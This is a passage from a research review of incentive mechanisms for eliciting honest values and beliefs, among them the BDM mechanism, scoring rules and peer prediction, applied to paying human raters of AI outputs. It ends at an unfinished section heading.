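Because small mistakes cost so little, people might take more care when the stakes are higher. Drichoutis and colleagues varied the chance that participants would receive any money from their decisions, using 100, 50, 1 and 0.2 percent, and told another group that the amounts were hypothetical. They also compared paying for one randomly chosen card with several ways of paying for all six.

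The chance of being paid made no significant difference. The average offer missed the card's value by 51 percent among people who were sure of payment, 50 percent among those with a 0.2 percent chance, and 55 percent among those who knew they would receive nothing. A 0.2 percent chance of payment divides the expected cost of a mistake by 500. If people had been weighing that cost against the trouble of avoiding the mistake, those with almost nothing at stake should have made larger errors.

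Bidders in second-price auctions did respond when Georganas and colleagues made their losses larger, but the two experiments changed different things. Bidders who hear that losses will count twentyfold learn that they can lose money under the rule and which way to move their bids to avoid it, while people who hear only that payment is more likely learn nothing about which offers are mistakes.

There is some evidence that incentives affect how well people understand the BDM. In *Cognitive costs and misperceived incentives*, Martin and Munoz-Rodriguez assume that understanding takes mental effort, and they found that mistakes depended on both the effort required and the benefit of understanding. Their model predicts that simplifying the rule will reduce mistakes more reliably than larger rewards would, and their data were consistent with this.

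Participants came closer to the value of the $3 card than to that of the $1 card. With a $6 ceiling, the average error was about 68 cents on the $3 card and $1.02 on the $1 card. Drichoutis and colleagues attribute this to larger incentives. It could also be due to where the values fall in the price range. Because $3 is in the middle and $1 is near the bottom, anyone who tends to name prices near the middle will seem more accurate about the $3 card.

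The same researchers also ran a second-price auction with four sellers, in which the lowest offer won and the winner received the amount of the second-lowest. Only about 20 percent of offers matched the card's value exactly, and 43 percent were within a tenth of it. Offers were more accurate than under the BDM, though the cards had different values and the participants were different people. Real rivals may be easier to reason about than a random price.

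### When a mistake looks like a preference

Researchers have long worried that the price range can influence the values people state in the BDM. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the upper price limit tends to influence what sellers ask for, and warns that studies with unrealistically high limits may have produced biased values. Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, found that people's valuations of ordinary goods also depended on the prices they were shown.

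With ordinary goods, an economist can explain this without assuming any mistake. A range of high prices may make a mug seem more valuable, so that people truly want more for it. According to *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*, the literature suggests that only such context-dependent preferences can explain the findings. But nobody should come to value a $2 card at $3 because the price ceiling rose. Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026) report in *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* that average offers for a card of fixed value rose steadily with the ceiling, and that attitudes to risk did not explain the increase. At least part of the effect must therefore come from how people respond to the mechanism, though some of it may still be a real change in preference when the object is a mug.

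Cason and Plott had a similar concern about the endowment effect, the finding that people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. The first-price misconception would produce such a gap even among people who value the object the same in both roles. Sellers who thought they would receive their asking price would ask for more than their value, and buyers who thought they would pay their bid would bid less than theirs. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014), in *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, tested this explanation and rejected it. Still, stated prices alone would not show whether a gap came from the misconception or from a real attachment to the object.

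### Measuring strength of preference in AI feedback

Ordinary comparisons record which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. A rater's click looks the same whether the better answer fixes a dangerous medical error or a spelling mistake. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer. They propose asking raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected such figures from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs of answers.

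The raters only stated an amount and no money changed hands, so they had no payment rule to misread. Whitfill and Slocum say that in an ideal setting one could collect the money. The BDM would be an obvious way to do that, but it would also introduce the misconceptions associated with it.

The harm from misunderstandings would depend on the version. Suppose a rater values one improvement at 10 cents and another at $5, and prices run up to $10. In the buying version, if she believed she would pay her own bid, she would do best to bid half her value each time, or 5 cents and $2.50. The second improvement would still count 50 times as much as the first. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's figures by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the figures vary, which would correct for the halving.

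In the selling version, the rater would start with the better answer and name the least she would accept to switch to the worse one. A rater with the first-price misconception would ask $5.05 to give up the trivial improvement and $7.50 to give up the important one, so the important one would count only about one and a half times as much. Dividing both figures by the same number would not restore the original ratio. Offers drawn toward the middle of the price range would distort the ratio similarly in either version. This matters because the training method treats one $5 improvement as worth exactly five $1 improvements.

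Whitfill and Slocum's checks on their data might not catch such errors. The amounts were smoothly distributed, and an example with a high amount involved a more serious flaw than one with a low amount. A model trained on the amounts also predicted unseen amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on plain choices. These are good signs that the amounts contain information, but a rater who compressed every value in the same way could pass all three checks, because the distorted amounts would still be smoothly distributed, correctly ordered and predictable.

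In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) used the BDM mechanism to value AI-generated text. 117 online participants rated answers from four unnamed models, then bid up to $15 for access to the one they had chosen, against a random price in the same range. Karim found no statistically significant link between how beautiful participants found a model's writing and how much they bid for access, and argues that users expect good style by default and don't see it as worth paying extra for.

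Bids from people who didn't understand the mechanism could produce the same result. If everyone had picked a number between $0 and $15 at random, bids would have averaged $7.50 with a standard deviation of $4.33. The actual average was $6.70 and the standard deviation $4.21. This doesn't show that people bid at random. Their true values might be spread just as widely, and 13 percent bid exactly zero, which random bidding would hardly ever produce. Karim also never carried out the purchases and accepts that the bids are hypothetical or only weakly incentivized, which may have hidden a real effect. If the same people had also bid on a card of known value, Karim could have estimated how much of the variation came from taste and how much from error.

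## Do proper scoring rules make people report what they believe?

A rater checking whether a citation is real may click "real" whether she is 95 percent confident or only 55 percent. To learn how confident she is, a company could ask for a probability and pay her by a proper scoring rule, under which people earn the most on average by stating the probability they believe.

### Why the payment uses squares

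Paying raters in proportion to the probability they gave the correct answer encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose a rater who reports a probability q that the citation is real earns q dollars if it is and 1 − q dollars if it isn't. If she thinks it is 80 percent likely to be real, she expects to earn 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q dollars. This increases with q, so she should report 100 percent. So should anyone whose belief is above 50 percent, and the company would learn no more than it does from a click.

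Glenn Brier's quadratic scoring rule, from 1950, solves this by deducting the square of the report's distance from the truth. With a maximum payment of $1, the rater earns:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true
- 1 − q² if the claim is false

Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, proves with a little calculus that the best report is the believed probability. Algebra gives the same answer and also shows what a misreport costs. If the rater believes the claim has probability p, her average earnings are

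p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Her report appears only in the last term, the squared gap between what she reports and what she believes. Any gap lowers her average earnings, so her best strategy is to report what she believes.

### Why caution pulls reports toward the center

That proof assumes the rater cares only about her average earnings. Suppose the maximum payment is $100 and she thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to be true. An honest report pays $96 if the claim is true and $36 if it is false, for an average of $84. A report of 50 percent pays $75 either way. Some people would give up $9 on average to avoid the chance of getting only $36, and many more would report something between 50 and 80 percent. Someone who values money by its square root, a common textbook form of risk aversion, does best by reporting about 74 percent.

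A company that receives a report of 74 percent therefore can't tell whether the rater believes 74 percent or believes 80 percent and is being cautious. The cautious rater understands the rule, but it isn't incentive compatible for her.

Healy describes two remedies that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1971. One is to keep the payments small, since people have less reason to be cautious over a dollar than over a hundred. The other is to pay in chances of winning a prize instead of in money.

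### Paying in chances of winning

The binarized scoring rule (BSR), which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, takes the second approach. It keeps the quadratic formula but uses the result as the probability of winning a fixed prize, say $8. A cautious person may prefer a sure $75 to a gamble between $96 and $36. But under the BSR she can only end up with $8 or nothing, so she can't choose a safe amount in between. Anyone who prefers $8 to nothing should therefore want the highest overall chance of winning it.

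The table shows the chances for several reports. The last column is the overall chance for someone who believes the claim is 80 percent likely to be true.

| Report | Chance of prize if true | Chance of prize if false | Overall chance with an 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
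| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The overall chance of winning again falls by (q − p)². With p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, it falls by 0.01, from 84 to 83 percent, which lowers the expected payment from an $8 prize by 8 cents. The incentives are similarly flat in the auction and BDM examples, for the same mathematical reason.

A different formula wouldn't help much. Healy shows that, among proper rules that pay in chances of winning a single prize, the BSR has the largest minimum penalty across beliefs for small misreports. A rule that penalized errors more than the BSR at some beliefs would penalize them less at others.

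The BSR also introduces a new requirement, which is that the rater must reduce a compound lottery to a single probability. To see that 80 percent is her best report, she has to combine an 80 percent chance of getting a 96 percent chance of winning the prize with a 20 percent chance of getting a 36 percent chance, and recognize that her overall chance is 84 percent. Healy describes the experimental evidence on whether people do this as mostly negative, though early tests of scoring rules were more encouraging.

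Someone who doesn't weigh each outcome by its probability may think it worthwhile to lower her report from 80 to 70 percent, because she loses 5 points if the claim is true and gains 15 if it is false. Danz and colleagues point out that when a person who is 99 percent sure reports 89 percent instead, her chance of winning rises from 2 to 21 percent in the unlikely case and falls only from 99.99 to 98.79 percent in the likely one.

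### A test with the answer on the screen

Danz and colleagues tested the BSR on undergraduates in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the computer selected either a red or a blue urn. Participants saw the chance of a red urn (2, 3, 5, 7 or 8 in ten) and then reported how likely they thought it was that the computer had picked red, so for this first report they only had to repeat the number they had just read. They then saw two balls from the selected urn, one at a time, and gave a new report after each. The prize was $8, and the experimenters paid for one report in each of two randomly chosen rounds.

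The instructions told the first 60 participants that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning, and explained in words how the computer would decide. As participants moved a slider, the screen showed their chance of winning with each urn. After every round, they learned which urn it had been and what chance of winning their reports had given them.

Even so, 41.5 percent of their reports were false, meaning they didn't match the odds shown on the screen. Eighty-five percent of participants gave at least one false report. False reports were off by about 17 points on average, so most were not slips of the finger. The rate of false reports didn't fall over the ten rounds. It was 24.6 percent when the odds were even and 52.8 percent when they were uneven. With uneven odds, false reports erred more often toward 50 percent than toward the nearer extreme.

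### What happened when participants knew less

People may have shown center bias because they found the task odd or because the payment rule led them to. To find out which, Danz and colleagues reran the experiment with about 60 new people each time, changing only what participants knew about the payment.

One group received the full information plus a calculator that showed the overall chance of winning for any belief and any report. An "uninformed" group learned only that honest reporting maximized the chance of winning an $8 prize. They could ask for the details at the end, and only one of the 60 did. A "description" group also heard how the computer would decide, but saw no numbers. A "feedback" group started with the same information as the uninformed group and then saw, after each round, the chance of winning their reports had given them.

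The first column of figures covers all reports of the stated odds, and the others cover only uneven odds. The last two columns don't add up to the one before them because a few false reports fell on the wrong side of 50 percent.

| What participants knew | False, all odds | False, uneven odds | Too close to 50% | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
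| Full information and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Only that honesty is best | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback group, rounds 1 and 2 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback group, rounds 9 and 10 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

People who knew the least about the incentives reported most honestly. Half of them repeated the stated odds correctly in all ten rounds, compared with 15 percent of the fully informed group. The BSR therefore fails the first condition for behavioral incentive compatibility, that information about the incentives should increase honest reporting. This doesn't mean that a company should hide its payment rule.

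With the calculator, reports were no longer biased toward the center, though many were still wrong. The calculator seems to have helped mainly people who did well on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants apparently still had to think about what the result meant, even though the calculator did the arithmetic.

The feedback group most resembles a rater who gradually learns a payment rule by working under it. Its false reports rose by more than half over ten rounds, and Danz and colleagues take this as further evidence that knowledge of the incentives causes center bias. Feedback clearly taught people to misreport, but it may have taught them a different mistake from center bias, because by the end their misreports were mostly too extreme. This may be because participants saw only the chance of winning they had earned with the urn that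 actually came up. That was usually the likelier urn, and a more extreme report would then have earned them a higher chance.

The later reports are harder to judge because participants had to work out probabilities from the colored balls, so a wrong answer may be an honest miscalculation. These reports were also pulled toward the center. When the correct answer was well away from 50 percent but not extreme, 11.6 percent of the fully informed group's reports were exactly 50 percent, compared with 2.9 percent of the uninformed group's.

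### Confusion or hedging?

A participant who reports 50 percent when the true probability is 80 percent may be confused, or may be hedging, which means deliberately accepting a lower overall chance of winning so that the chance is similar whichever urn comes up. Danz and colleagues found examples of both in the comments they collected after the experiment. One self-described risk-averse participant mostly stayed near 50 percent because it gave a 75 percent chance of the prize regardless of the urn. Another kept the two chances equal because they mistakenly believed this would earn the most money.

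When the odds are 80 percent, both participants would cut their chance of winning from 84 to 75 percent. The first seems to understand the rule but to want something the theory leaves out, while the second has a game form misconception. An employer could not tell from their reports which participant had the misconception.

Danz and colleagues compare the groups to estimate how much each cause contributes to false reports when the odds are uneven. They attribute 38 percent of the false reports to the task itself, because that share occurred even without details of the incentives. Another 25 percent disappeared when people had the calculator, so they attribute those to trouble combining odds. The remaining 37 percent come from something else about the incentives, which could include hedging. That share is probably an upper limit on hedging, because the calculator can't have cleared up everyone's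 confusion. Participants who avoided risk in separate choices between gambles and sure amounts were no more likely to misreport or to lean toward the center, so ordinary risk aversion doesn't seem to be the explanation.

In the direct test, Danz and colleagues removed the reporting task and offered 162 people a choice among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue, with the same chances of winning as under the BSR. They told participants that the red ticket had either a 20 or 30 percent chance of counting, and did not suggest that any choice was correct. Under the BSR's logic, one pair is best in each case, but most people chose a different one. When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, 50.6 percent of people chose a pair whose two chances of winning were too similar, and 19.8 percent erred toward the nearer extreme. With a 30 percent chance, the figures were 38.3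 and 18.5 percent.

Participants in this test didn't report beliefs, so misunderstanding what it means to report one can't explain their choices. The result shows that the BSR's incentives, offered as a plain choice, don't lead most people to the option that honest reporting would give them. It doesn't prove that they were hedging, because some may have combined the odds incorrectly.

### How biased reports changed a conclusion

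Danz and colleagues found that 70 percent of the BSR studies they reviewed gave participants some numbers about the incentives. To see how this can affect a finding, they repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, in which men entered competitions more often than women, partly because men were more confident of winning.

In the new version, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, added up two-digit numbers for two minutes at a time. They first earned 50 cents per correct answer, then competed in groups of four for $2 per correct answer, with nothing for the losers. For a third round, they chose between the two schemes. At the end, they reported how likely they were to have come first, second, third or fourth in the competition, under a BSR with a $4 prize. Some saw the exact chances of winning the prize for each report, and the others heard only that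 accurate reporting was best.

Among the 74 who saw no numbers, men rated their chance of having come first about 15 points higher than equally successful women did. Women were about 26 points less likely to choose the competition, and accounting for confidence reduced that gap to 15 points. Among the 68 who saw the numbers, the confidence gap was only 4 points and not statistically significant. The gap in choosing the competition was 36 points, and 38 after accounting for confidence. A researcher would conclude that confidence explains a good part of the gender gap in choosing the competition if they had only the first sample, and none of it if they had only the second.

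The men's reports had moved most, as one would expect if seeing numbers about the incentives makes confident people report closer to the middle. But the samples are small, and the two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, about 1.4 times the standard error implied by the published figures, so chance could have produced a difference that large. The result is more credible because it matches the pattern in the urn experiment, and because the results for the group without numbers agreed with those of the original study, which had used a much simpler question about rank.

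### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*. They confirmed the center bias, and it held up in their robustness checks, so an error in the original analysis is less likely. But they used data from the same participants, so they couldn't test whether other people would behave the same way.

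Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered an experiment at the Technical University Bergakademie Freiberg that could have shown this. Participants would estimate chances in the UK National Lottery with or without information about the BSR. He planned to recruit 140 people at a conference in October 2025 but recruited only eight, too few to settle the question. The registry lists no data or paper.

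Danz and colleagues also ran their information test on the original quadratic rule, online and with 60 participants in each group. False reports rose from 25.6 to 39.2 percent when people saw the incentives. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, applied a similar test to the BDM mechanism for probabilities. Revealing the incentives again increased false reports, which Sun attributes to misunderstanding. Participants spent as long on the tasks with the information as without it, so it did not seem to make them work less.

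### Center bias without any incentive details

Besides payment, the way a question is divided can pull reports toward the middle. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) found this even with incentives that he regards as behaviorally compatible, where participants got no numbers about the incentives' effects. One group, asked how likely they were to rank first out of four as opposed to not first, said 38 percent on average. A second group, which gave a probability for each of the four ranks, put first place at 22 percent.

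Zihlmann's explanation is that people mix what they believe with a default that treats every listed option as equally likely:

report = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

The default is 50 percent when there are two options and 25 percent when there are four. If both groups give the default the same weight, the 25-point difference in defaults produced the 16-point difference in reports, so α is about 0.64. Either group's average report then implies a belief of about 17 percent. These participants thought they had less than an equal chance of coming first, although the first group's reports made them look overconfident.

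The uninformed students in Pittsburgh showed no such pull, but they were shown the correct probability. People seem to rely on a default when they have to produce the number themselves, as a rater checking a citation would. A rater could then understand the payment rule perfectly, intend to be honest, and still report a number closer to 50 percent than her actual belief, and making the rule clearer would not correct that.

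### The BDM mechanism for probabilities

The BDM mechanism offers another way to pay for a probability, and it doesn't require anyone to combine odds. To elicit how likely a rater thinks it is that a citation is real, the company would proceed as follows:

1. She states a probability, say 80 percent.
2. A computer draws a number from 0 to 100.
3. If the number is no higher than her report, she wins the prize if the citation is real.
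4. If it is higher, she enters a lottery in which the number is her percentage chance of winning the same prize.

Healy presents this as a list of 100 choices. In each row, the rater chooses between a bet that pays $8 if the citation is real and a lottery that pays $8 with a fixed chance, which rises from 1 percent in row 1 to 100 percent in row 100. If she believes the citation is 80 percent likely to be real, she should prefer the bet until row 80 and the lottery after that. A report of 70 percent would give her the lottery in rows 71 to 80, where the bet is at least as good. She only has to prefer the better option in each row, which is a weaker requirement than the BSR's.

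The financial penalty is weaker too. With the computer's number equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, her overall chance of winning is

qp + (1 − q²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (q − p)²/2

so a misreport costs half as much as under the BSR. Reporting 70 percent with an 80 percent belief lowers her chance of winning from 82 to 81.5 percent. An economist who asks only what the rater must be able to reason through would favor the BDM, while one who looks at the cost of error would favor the BSR.

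### Do incentives improve reports at all?

The studies that Danz and colleagues cite in favor of incentives measure success in different ways. Some compare reports with known probabilities or with what later happened. Others check whether people's reports are consistent with one another, or with how they then act. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) summarizes earlier laboratory work as finding that reports paid by proper scoring rules predict people's own behavior better than unpaid reports do, but are no closer to the truth.

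Reports that better predict behavior are useful. If a person's bet on an event matches the probability she stated, the report probably reflects a belief she holds, even if the belief is wrong. But a payer who wants correct judgments also needs the belief to be accurate.

The rules are also complicated. In a review comparing the effectiveness of the main methods, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) call the BSR a "very complex mechanism" and the BDM only "more complex", as Burdea and Woon note. Danz and colleagues (2024) conclude in their review that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

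### Evidence from online workers

Most of these experiments used university students in a supervised room. AI raters more often work alone at a screen, vary more in age and schooling, and may want to finish quickly. Burdea and Woon recruited participants who were much more like AI raters. They found 470 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to the BSR, the BDM for probabilities, or flat pay. Flat pay was 20 cents for each part of the study, and the other two groups could win 40 cents per part. Burdea and Woon explained both rules fully in words but showed few numbers, because they had seen an early version of Danz and colleagues' results. They told the BSR and BDM groups that accurate reporting gave them the best chance of a bonus.

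Participants had the most trouble understanding the BDM. They answered 47 percent of the comprehension questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 73 percent under the BSR and 72 percent under flat pay. These figures are hard to compare because the questions differed between groups, but participants also rated the BDM the hardest to understand, even though it doesn't require them to combine odds. Reading about the BDM or the BSR and answering the questions took a little over two and a half minutes, compared with about one minute for flat pay.

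The BDM and BSR did little to improve accuracy on questions about dice and other events with known odds. Reports were exactly right 59.5 percent of the time under flat pay, 53.6 percent under the BDM and 61.6 percent under the BSR, and the differences were not statistically significant. Participants' skill with numbers mattered far more than how Burdea and Woon paid them. Those with low scores on a short probability quiz were 43 percentage points less likely to be exactly right. Both rules appeared to help people without a college degree, whose accuracy rose to about the level of graduates on flat pay.

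Incentives worked better when participants judged factual statements, such as whether more Americans work in coal than in solar power. Under the BSR, the share who reported exactly 50 percent was 8.5 points lower than under flat pay, and the share on the correct side of 50 percent was 8.8 points higher. If the people who left the midpoint had been guessing, about half would have landed on the correct side, raising that share by only about 4 points. The larger rise suggests that some of them had thought about the question, although the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. People under the BSR were also less likely than those on flat pay to answer 50 percent when asked how likely other participants were to know the answers. The BDM had weaker effects.

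Participants on flat pay may thus report 50 percent because it is the quickest way to finish, while those paid under a BSR with the chances displayed may report it as a hedge. Burdea and Woon's BSR group had a reason to think but few numbers they could use to hedge. This could be why the rule moved their reports away from 50 percent, when it had moved the Pittsburgh students' reports toward it.

Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) report results less favorable to incentives in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*. They compared the same two rules with asking people what they think without incentives (unincentivized introspection), using only events with known probabilities. The BSR systematically produced larger errors than unincentivized introspection. The BDM also reduced accuracy, but by less. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation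 Online?*, a summary on the research network's blog, people who were good with numbers made smaller errors under the BDM, and people who found the BDM difficult often worked harder and did better as a result. Neither was true of the BSR.

Judging whether a citation is real is more like the factual quiz than the dice task, because the rater doesn't have the answer in front of her. A payment that gets her to think could be worthwhile even if it somewhat distorts what she reports. She would also learn the rule once and might use it for months, so the extra minutes of instruction matter less than they do in a 14-minute study. But months of payments would teach her more about the rule than Burdea and Woon told their participants, and the Pittsburgh feedback group became less honest within ten rounds. Nobody in these experiments rated AI outputs, and none of the online workers used a scoring rule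 for long enough to show which effect would be larger.

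## What happens when raters are paid by comparing their answers with other raters' answers?

A proper scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the report with, such as whether a citation is real. A company can't look up whether a reply is condescending, but it may have several raters' opinions of the same reply. Peer prediction sets each rater's pay by comparing her report with the other raters' reports.

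### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays a rater whenever her answer matches a randomly chosen rater's. Suppose a match pays $1, and she expects 70 percent of the other raters to call a reply polite and the rest to call it condescending. She can then expect to earn 70 cents for answering "polite" and 30 cents for answering "condescending", whatever she thinks of the reply herself. A rater who wants to earn the most will therefore give the answer she expects most others to give.

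*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can check. In one example, someone labeling a photograph knows that it shows an Iberian lynx. If she doubts that other people will recognize the species, she does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

Agreement payments can still work when the obvious answer is also the one the payer wants. Lehmann describes a 2004 computer game in which two players labeled the same image and scored if their labels matched. He takes it as a sign that even a very simple rule could improve on just asking. Problems arise when a rater expects most other raters to disagree.

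### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a rule meant to remove the advantage of siding with the majority. It gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than the raters collectively predicted. Each rater answers two questions:

1. Is this reply condescending?
2. What percentage of raters will say that it is?

Her answer to the first question then earns an information score:

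score = ln(share of raters who gave that answer / geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it)

The geometric mean of n predictions is the nth root of their product. Raters earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

Suppose 40 of 100 raters say "condescending", and each of them predicts that 50 percent will say so. The other 60 say "polite" and predict that 25 percent will say "condescending". The geometric mean of the predictions for "condescending" is 33 percent, and the actual share is 40 percent, so that answer scores ln(40/33) = 0.19. For "polite", the geometric mean is 64 percent and the actual share is 60 percent, so it scores ln(60/64) = −0.06. The minority answer therefore earns more, whereas under the $1 agreement payment it would have earned about 40 cents and the majority answer about 60 cents.

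A rater still needs a reason to expect her own opinion to score well. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain this with a survey about exaggerating tax deductions. People who have done it tend to think it more common than people who haven't. Someone who has exaggerated therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, because it includes guesses from people who haven't. This leads her to expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. Someone who has never exaggerated expects "no" to be surprisingly common, for the same reason. The argument applies even to someone who knows she is in the minority.

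The proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they all start with the same belief about the group, and that each uses the laws of probability to update that belief based on her own opinion. Weaver and Prelec doubt that a real survey meets these conditions, since even people who give the same answer make quite different predictions. A rater also can't work out her score as she answers, because it depends on everyone else's answers and predictions.

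### Honesty pays only if others are honest

Peer-based payments offer a weaker guarantee than second-price auctions or the BDM mechanism. Honesty is only an equilibrium, not a dominant strategy, which means it is each rater's best choice if she believes the others are being honest too. The same payment rule usually has other equilibria, in which everyone does best by giving answers unrelated to their opinions.

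A Halloween game devised by Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, makes the problem easy to see. Three children visit a house, and each secretly receives one candy. In one type of house, 20 percent of the candies are M&M's, and in the other, 70 percent are. The rest are gummy bears, and the two types of house are equally likely. A clown then asks each child which candy she got. He pays her according to her answer and that of one other child, chosen at random:

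| Her answer | The other child says M&M's | The other child says gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the other children are honest, a child earns more on average by being honest too. If she got M&M's, there is a 59 percent chance that the other child did too, so the truth earns her 92 cents on average and a lie earns 67. If she got gummy bears, the truth earns 90 cents on average and a lie earns 57. Averaged over both candies, honesty pays 91 cents.

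But if all three say "M&M's" whatever they received, each gets $1.50 and the clown learns nothing about the house. If they all say "gummy bears", each gets $1.20. When the others always say "M&M's", an honest child with gummy bears earns only 30 cents.

### What happened when workers played the game

Gao and colleagues recruited 3,533 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a pilot and the main experiment, in which 1,988 people played. Everyone read an 11-page tutorial, mostly pictures, and then had three attempts to score at least 80 percent on a quiz. Of those who tried it, 79 percent passed. The workers played in fixed groups for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other but could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Each worker earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

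The game had five versions. The first used the payments above, and the second paid the same for matching on either candy. In the third and fourth, people played in groups of four and each player's payment depended on all the others' answers, which let the researchers make unanimous answers less attractive. In the fifth, people played alone for a flat 90 cents per round.

| Version | Average pay if everyone is honest | Pay if everyone gives the same answer | Average pay in the experiment |
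|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One match pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | $1.13 |
| 2. Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | $1.05 |
| 3. Unanimity is unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.87 |
| 4. Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.57 |
| 5. Flat pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 |

In the first version, a third of the players said "M&M's" throughout, and another third switched to doing so during the game. The share of groups in which everyone followed that strategy rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent. Only about 15 percent of players were honest throughout, and at most 5 percent of groups ended up with every player honest. In the second version, 36 percent of groups settled on "gummy bears".

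Making unanimity unattractive eliminated it but did not restore honesty. No group in the third or fourth version settled on honest reporting, and only 20 and 16 percent of players, respectively, were honest throughout. With flat pay, two thirds were honest throughout the game, although they had nothing to gain from it.

### Did the workers misunderstand the rule?

A bidder who offers $12 for a $10 object loses money by misreporting, at least on average, but the players in the first two versions earned more by misreporting than they would have if everyone had been honest. In the exit survey for the second version, players said they had deliberately settled on gummy bears after noticing that these were the more likely candy. To do that, they had to understand the payment table and the odds fairly well, so a better tutorial would probably have helped them coordinate sooner.

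Players' behavior in the third version looks more like confusion. More than half used a strategy close to choosing at random, and average earnings fell slightly below the honest level. Gao and colleagues suggest that players may have found the rule too complicated to decide what to do, although everyone answering at random is also an equilibrium of that game. By the end of the fourth version, about a quarter of the players were always saying "M&M's". Few groups were unanimous and average earnings were again above the honest level, so this doesn't look like a mistake, even though unanimity paid only 15 cents.

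Peer-based payments can fail in two ways that call for opposite remedies. Clearer instructions might help a rater that is confused about the payments, but they will only confirm the strategy of one that has understood it is paid for matching other raters' answers.

Several features of the experiment made coordination easier than it would be in most rating work. The same few people played together round after round and saw each other's earlier claims. The researchers stressed in the instructions that players could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check, because they worried that workers would otherwise fear punishment for misreporting. Honesty took no effort, since the candy was on the screen. The flat-pay players also played alone, so they had nobody to coordinate with.

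Even if a company keeps raters' answers secret and pairs each rater with a different stranger every time, raters could still talk to each other elsewhere. Gao and colleagues monitored online forums where workers trade information about tasks, and answered questions there to stop people from discussing the game. Raters may also be able to coordinate without talking if there is an obvious rule of thumb, such as choosing the longer answer.

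### Can a cleverer formula prevent coordination?

Theorists have designed rules under which giving the same answer every time earns nothing. One of them, correlated agreement, pays a rater for matching a peer on the same task and deducts the same amount for matching that peer on unrelated tasks. Suppose honest raters agree on 70 percent of comparisons, and the company shuffles the order of the two answers, so that choices on unrelated tasks match half the time. If a match is worth $1, an honest rater earns an average of 70 − 50 = 20 cents per task. If all raters always pick the first answer, they match on unrelated tasks as often as on the same task, so the deduction cancels the payment and they earn nothing.

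But if everyone picks the longer answer, they match on every shared task and on only half of the unrelated ones, which earns them 50 cents. The formula removes the reward for coordinating on a constant answer, but it still rewards coordinating on anything that varies from task to task and is quick to see. A rater who thought her peers were going by length would expect to earn less by reading carefully.

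Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested correlated agreement on people. For a week, 891 online workers made forecasts about sports, politics and entertainment. The tutorial showed them how their bonus would change as they moved their forecast but did not give the formula. Workers who received daily payments based on their peers' forecasts updated their own more often than workers paid only by a scoring rule applied at the end, but their forecasts were generally no more accurate. The most accurate groups were generally the one with the scoring rule alone and another that had the scoring rule plus a daily ranking against peers.

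Another option is to choose better peers. Lehmann describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", a group selected for their forecasting skill. These participants were more accurate than those who had no incentive, and about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the actual outcome. If a participant believes that the experts are close to the truth, her best estimate of the truth is also her best estimate of what they said. This works for questions of fact, but on questions of taste it would pay raters to imitate the experts.

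### When people hear that honesty pays

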